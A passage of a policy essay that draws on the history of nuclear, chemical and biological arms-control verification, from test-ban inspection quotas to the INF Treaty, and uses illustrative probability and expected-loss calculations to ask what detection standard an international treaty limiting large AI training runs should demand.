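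The negotiators reduced the problem by raising the minimum size of test they had to detect. In February 1960, the United States proposed banning underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. American officials then settled on inspecting 20% of the unidentified tremors above that level, about 20 a year. The Soviet government accepted the threshold, provided that smaller tests also stopped while scientists worked on detecting them. The two sides hoped to settle the number of inspections at a Paris summit in May, but the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks beforehand and the summit collapsed.

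In July 1960, the Soviet government offered three inspections a year. It withdrew the offer in late 1961, then offered "two or three" at the end of 1962. The United States lowered its figure from 20 to between 8 and 10, and then to seven. President Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but Soviet diplomats would not go above three. Khrushchev claimed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that a few inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. In March 1963, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not increase the Soviet offer.

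A simple calculation shows how much the difference mattered. If about 20 inspections covered 20% of unidentified tremors, there were roughly 100 such tremors a year. Suppose five of these were secret tests, inspectors chose sites at random, and they always recognised a test site when they visited one. The table gives their chance of catching at least one test with 100 tremors and with 40, an invented figure for a corrected earthquake count.

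| Inspections a year | 100 unidentified tremors | 40 unidentified tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 34% |
| 7 | 31% | 64% |
| 20 | 68% | 98% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three at the same earthquake count, but three with the lower count are slightly better than seven with the higher one. Better seismology could therefore have helped more than the four inspections the governments were arguing about. By 1962, US researchers in the Vela programme had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small tremors than American officials had thought. The Soviet government took this as proof that inspections were unnecessary. American officials lowered their demand but still wanted inspections to deter cheating. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the American position look unwarranted.

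The real chances could have been higher, because inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites. They could also have been lower, because Brown thought that even inspecting the right site would probably find nothing. Neither number was close to certainty. A 95% chance of catching a single secret test among 100 tremors would have required 95 inspections.

Some American officials accepted imperfect detection. In March 1959, Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter told colleagues that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". McCone worried that this was a new idea, though others said it had guided the test-ban talks from the start. In 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that an imperfect ban was less risky for the United States than no ban at all, a comparison that a worst-case standard doesn't require.

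### What else divided the sides

Burr and Montford think that other problems would have blocked a complete test ban even if the two sides had settled their difference of four inspections a year. The two sides still disagreed about how inspections would work, and many people in both governments wanted to continue testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that only "an energetic test program in all environments" would keep American weapons superior, and they could probably have defeated a treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. Khrushchev faced pressure from his own military, and he feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness as well as any secret tests.

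Detection also had little to do with the end of the voluntary pause in nuclear testing. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the pause lasted nearly three years despite doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. It had announced its decision the day before, so no inspection system could have prevented the violation.

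The political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, gives the best general explanation of when governments agree on verification. She finds that they agree when the key players at home and abroad want the agreement and believe that workable verification will not have intolerable drawbacks. She gives two reasons why they fail. Rivals tend to choose adversarial forms of verification, which encourage both sides to seek an advantage by cheating or spying. Opponents of arms control also make the real difficulties worse in order to block it.

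A later negotiation supports her second point. In the 1970s the superpowers signed treaties limiting the size of underground explosions, which they observed but did not ratify. They renegotiated the verification rules from 1982 to 1990. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude in *The politics of verification* that these talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends, although the talks also produced new procedures and useful precedents.

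The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could check the other without inspections. Khrushchev had rejected such a partial ban until that spring. After he accepted one in a speech on 2 July, negotiators finished the treaty within the month, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

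Under the partial treaty, the three signatories stopped spreading fallout, which may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, according to a government study that Burr and Montford cite. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race, and the superpowers went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests. The equivalent for AI would be a treaty that limited only runs too large to hide. Both governments could probably verify it, but its value would depend on what smaller runs could produce.

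### The retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

In two negotiations in the 1980s and early 1990s, the United States retreated from its own demands for inspections once it looked likely to get them. These cases don't fit the pattern that the test-ban talks might suggest, in which democracies want inspections and closed societies refuse them.

In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators softened their demand for challenge inspections in August 1987. Time reported that some hard-liners had seen the demand as a way to make the Soviet Union reject a treaty, but that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies opposed it because they feared the Soviet Union would accept it. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

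The Reagan administration also had a more respectable reason for accepting less access. Both sides had just agreed to abolish these missiles worldwide instead of keeping 100 each. Under a total ban, a single missile is a violation, so inspectors don't need to count the rest. Changing what a treaty prohibits can therefore reduce how much access inspectors need to reach a given probability of detection.

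The chemical weapons talks followed a similar course. In 1984, Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva and called for inspections "anywhere, any time, and no right of refusal" (Los Angeles Times, 1991). According to the U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection*, however, the draft required access only to places that the inspected state's government controlled. That would have covered almost every building in the Soviet Union, where the state owned nearly everything, but left out most private American companies.

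In July 1991, with Bush now president, the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing weaker rules. His administration wanted to protect military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. China and most developing countries wanted even weaker rules, while France and Canada led the opposition to the change. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, records that France proposed stricter amendments, reportedly with Soviet support. The Soviet Union had been the country most afraid of inspectors in 1963, but by 1991 it apparently wanted stricter inspections than the United States would accept.

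Dropping "any time, anywhere" inspections probably helped the negotiators finish. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper opposing the treaty, lists this among the concessions that sped up the talks. The final treaty was still far from weak, because members cannot refuse a challenge inspection. They can, however, cover sensitive equipment and wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before letting them into the site. Copying this delay into an AI treaty would be unwise, because chemical residues can last much longer than that, but the operator of a hidden data centre could wipe its records in an afternoon.

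### The missile treaty and the ban on biological weapons

Despite these retreats, governments accepted strict verification in the 1987 INF Treaty, which gave inspectors extraordinary access for 13 years. General Roland Lajoie, who led the American inspection agency, described its first months of work in *The INF Treaty*. Soviet officials had claimed that the SS-20 missile was too unstable to leave its canister, but they eventually took one out and separated its two stages, which inspectors measured and weighed with American equipment. At a missile test site, some of his inspectors stepped inside an open canister to get out of the rain. Lajoie remarked that four years earlier he would have been in serious trouble for going within 100 miles of the site.

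Intrusive verification is therefore negotiable when both governments want the agreement enough. But Lajoie stressed that the treaty did not allow "anyplace, anytime" inspections, and that he could send people only to the 133 facilities the Soviet Union had listed. The United States relied on satellites and spies to look for secret missile bases elsewhere. The treaty would be a good model for detailed inspections of declared data centres, but it doesn't show that rivals would let each other search for undeclared ones.

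The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is evidence against making verification too weak. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not establish the cause until the early 1990s, when the political climate had changed.

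Governments later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts assessed 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and negotiators then worked on a protocol until 2001, when the chairman circulated a 210-page draft. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would endanger national security and commercial secrets. By their reasoning, no version would have been acceptable, because stronger verification would also have been more intrusive.

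The failure of the Biological Weapons Convention is still a poor argument for the worst-case standard. The Soviet programme was so large that a much less demanding system might have found it, and the programme did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. The United States had also given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, so it lost less by signing than it would have if the treaty had been its only reason to disarm.

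### How doubt and access affect each other

Daley describes a feedback loop that could make a standard harder to agree on the longer the parties negotiate. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see. The other side is then less sure that that government is complying, and politicians or officials who dislike the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard. A higher standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

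Daley thinks that better monitoring technology could make agreement harder, because a host that expects it to reveal more secrets might give it less access. He writes that some of the objections will point to real defects, but others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

Whether the loop destroys an agreement depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose a spying scandal leads the host to withdraw 10 points of access on some agreed scale. The other side asks for tougher inspections, and the host responds by withdrawing another 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total loss is

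10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 points,

which is twice the original loss but may be tolerable. If each round of demands instead made the host withdraw as much as it had in the round before, the losses would never stop growing and the talks would fail. (All figures are invented.) Daley doesn't estimate the strength of these reactions, and history points in both directions. The loop resembles the American debate over cavities and earthquakes around 1960, but in the late 1980s it seems to have run backwards, when inspections produced trust and trust made more inspections acceptable.

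Daley proposes slowing the loop by testing the doubts as well as the monitoring equipment. A panel that both sides trust would examine possible ways to cheat. It would use assumptions agreed in advance, have results independently repeated, and state publicly how uncertain they are. The error about Soviet earthquakes is a good argument for such a panel, because scientists outside a secret programme would probably have found it long before 1962 if they had been able to check the numbers.

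One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that developed and tested methods later used to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work lasted two decades, and Daley accepts that AI policy can't wait that long. He suggests short testing cycles, which could begin with unofficial exercises before governments have fixed their positions.

### Counting the chance of refusal

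The earlier example of expected losses assumed that the other side had already agreed to inspections. To include the chance that it refuses, let a be the chance that it accepts a standard and L the expected loss under the resulting agreement, taken from the earlier table. Suppose also that having no agreement has an expected loss of 60 units. The total is then

a × L + (1 − a) × 60.

Suppose the other side has a 60% chance of accepting 80% detection, a 40% chance of accepting 95%, and a 5% chance of accepting 99%. For 80% detection with c = 0.1 and q = 1, the earlier loss was 22, so the total is 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 60 = 37.2. (As before, c is the chance of cheating, q is the chance that a hidden run would be decisive, and the numbers are invented.)

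| Assumptions | 80% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection | Best request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, q = 0.1 | 26.4 | 38.6 | 58.5 | 80% |
| c = 0.1, q = 1 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 58.6 | 80% |
| c = 1, q = 1 | 145.2 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 95% |

Without the risk of refusal, the best choices were 80%, 95% and 99% detection. With that risk included, the mildest system is best in the middle row, which represents the worst-case standard, even though 95% detection would be twice as good if the other side accepted it. Asking for 99% is barely better than not negotiating, because the other side will nearly always refuse.

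However, a mild standard can be worse than no agreement. If the other side is certain to cheat and any hidden run would be decisive, an agreement with 80% detection has an expected loss of 202, compared with 60 with no agreement. The government should then ask for 95% or stay out. This part of the case for strictness is sound, because a weak agreement can encourage a country to relax while its rival cheats.

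A small change would also reverse the advantage of 80% in the middle row. If the chance of acceptance for 95% detection rose from 40% to 47%, for example because the inspections exposed fewer secrets, 95% would become the better request. The result also depends on the figure of 60 for the expected loss without an agreement. Someone who thinks that AI could give a rival a decisive advantage in secret may think it could do the same in an open race, and should then expect a greater loss without an agreement too. In the bottom row, an agreement with 80% detection would be better than none if that loss were above 202. People probably disagree about whether the same treaty is verifiable because they make different judgements of this kind. According to the Stimson Center, such assessments depend on assumptions about the other states' motives, the military value of cheating and the chance of responding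 in time.

### When refusal is cheap

The table assumes that a government can make only one offer. If it can return with a milder proposal after a refusal, asking for more at the start makes sense. Suppose that anyone who would accept 95% detection would also accept 80%. With c = 0.1 and q = 1, a government that asks for 95% and falls back on 80% gets the strict agreement 40% of the time, the milder one 20% of the time, and none 40% of the time. Its expected loss is

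0.4 × 11 + 0.2 × 22 + 0.4 × 60 = 32.8,

which is better than the 37.2 from asking for 80% immediately. The strategy remains better as long as a refusal costs less than about 7 units. Opening with 99% would still be a mistake, because under these assumptions that system costs more than it is worth even if the other side accepts it.

Refusals in the test-ban talks did harm. Each year of disagreement left more time for a crisis such as the loss of the U-2, and American officials who had described a high number of inspections as necessary found it harder to defend a lower one to the Senate. A rival that expects a milder offer also has a reason to reject the strict one. These delays might be acceptable in a slow negotiation over warships, but they would do much more harm in AI, where developers could pass the limit under discussion before the negotiators had agreed on it.

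A government that doesn't want an agreement loses little if the other side refuses its request. If it puts the loss from having no agreement at 5 units instead of 60, the totals in the middle row become 15.2 for 80% detection, 7.4 for 95% and 6.3 for 99%. The strictest request now has the lowest total because the other side will almost certainly refuse it. The hard-liners in the missile talks reasoned this way, and a demand for near-perfect detection of hidden runs could likewise come from someone who would rather keep racing.

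At present, even a 60% chance of acceptance is a generous assumption for any limit on AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two countries shouldn't yet attempt an arms-control bargain. They want technical experts to exchange information about testing and safety, with neither side making its actions conditional on the other's. Such an exchange would need no detection standard, but it also wouldn't limit AI development. It could build the trust and shared technical knowledge that later negotiators would need.

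Leaders could become much more likely to accept strict standards if they grew more afraid of AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, expect governments that shared their view of the danger to accept quite invasive inspections. They describe "verification at gunpoint", in which a country faces the destruction of its AI infrastructure if it can't prove it has stopped. They still don't expect perfect detection, and one of them guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring.

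This reply is persuasive because the acceptance chances in the example aren't fixed, but it depends on what leaders fear. If they believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, a hidden run is nearly as dangerous to the cheater as to its rivals, and both sides have good reason to open their data centres. The worst-case standard is based on a different fear, that a hidden run would let its owner dominate. Leaders who believe that have a motive to attempt one themselves. Daley similarly argues that a country already ahead, if its lead could become permanent, would have little reason to join an agreement that gave its rivals enough warning to catch up.
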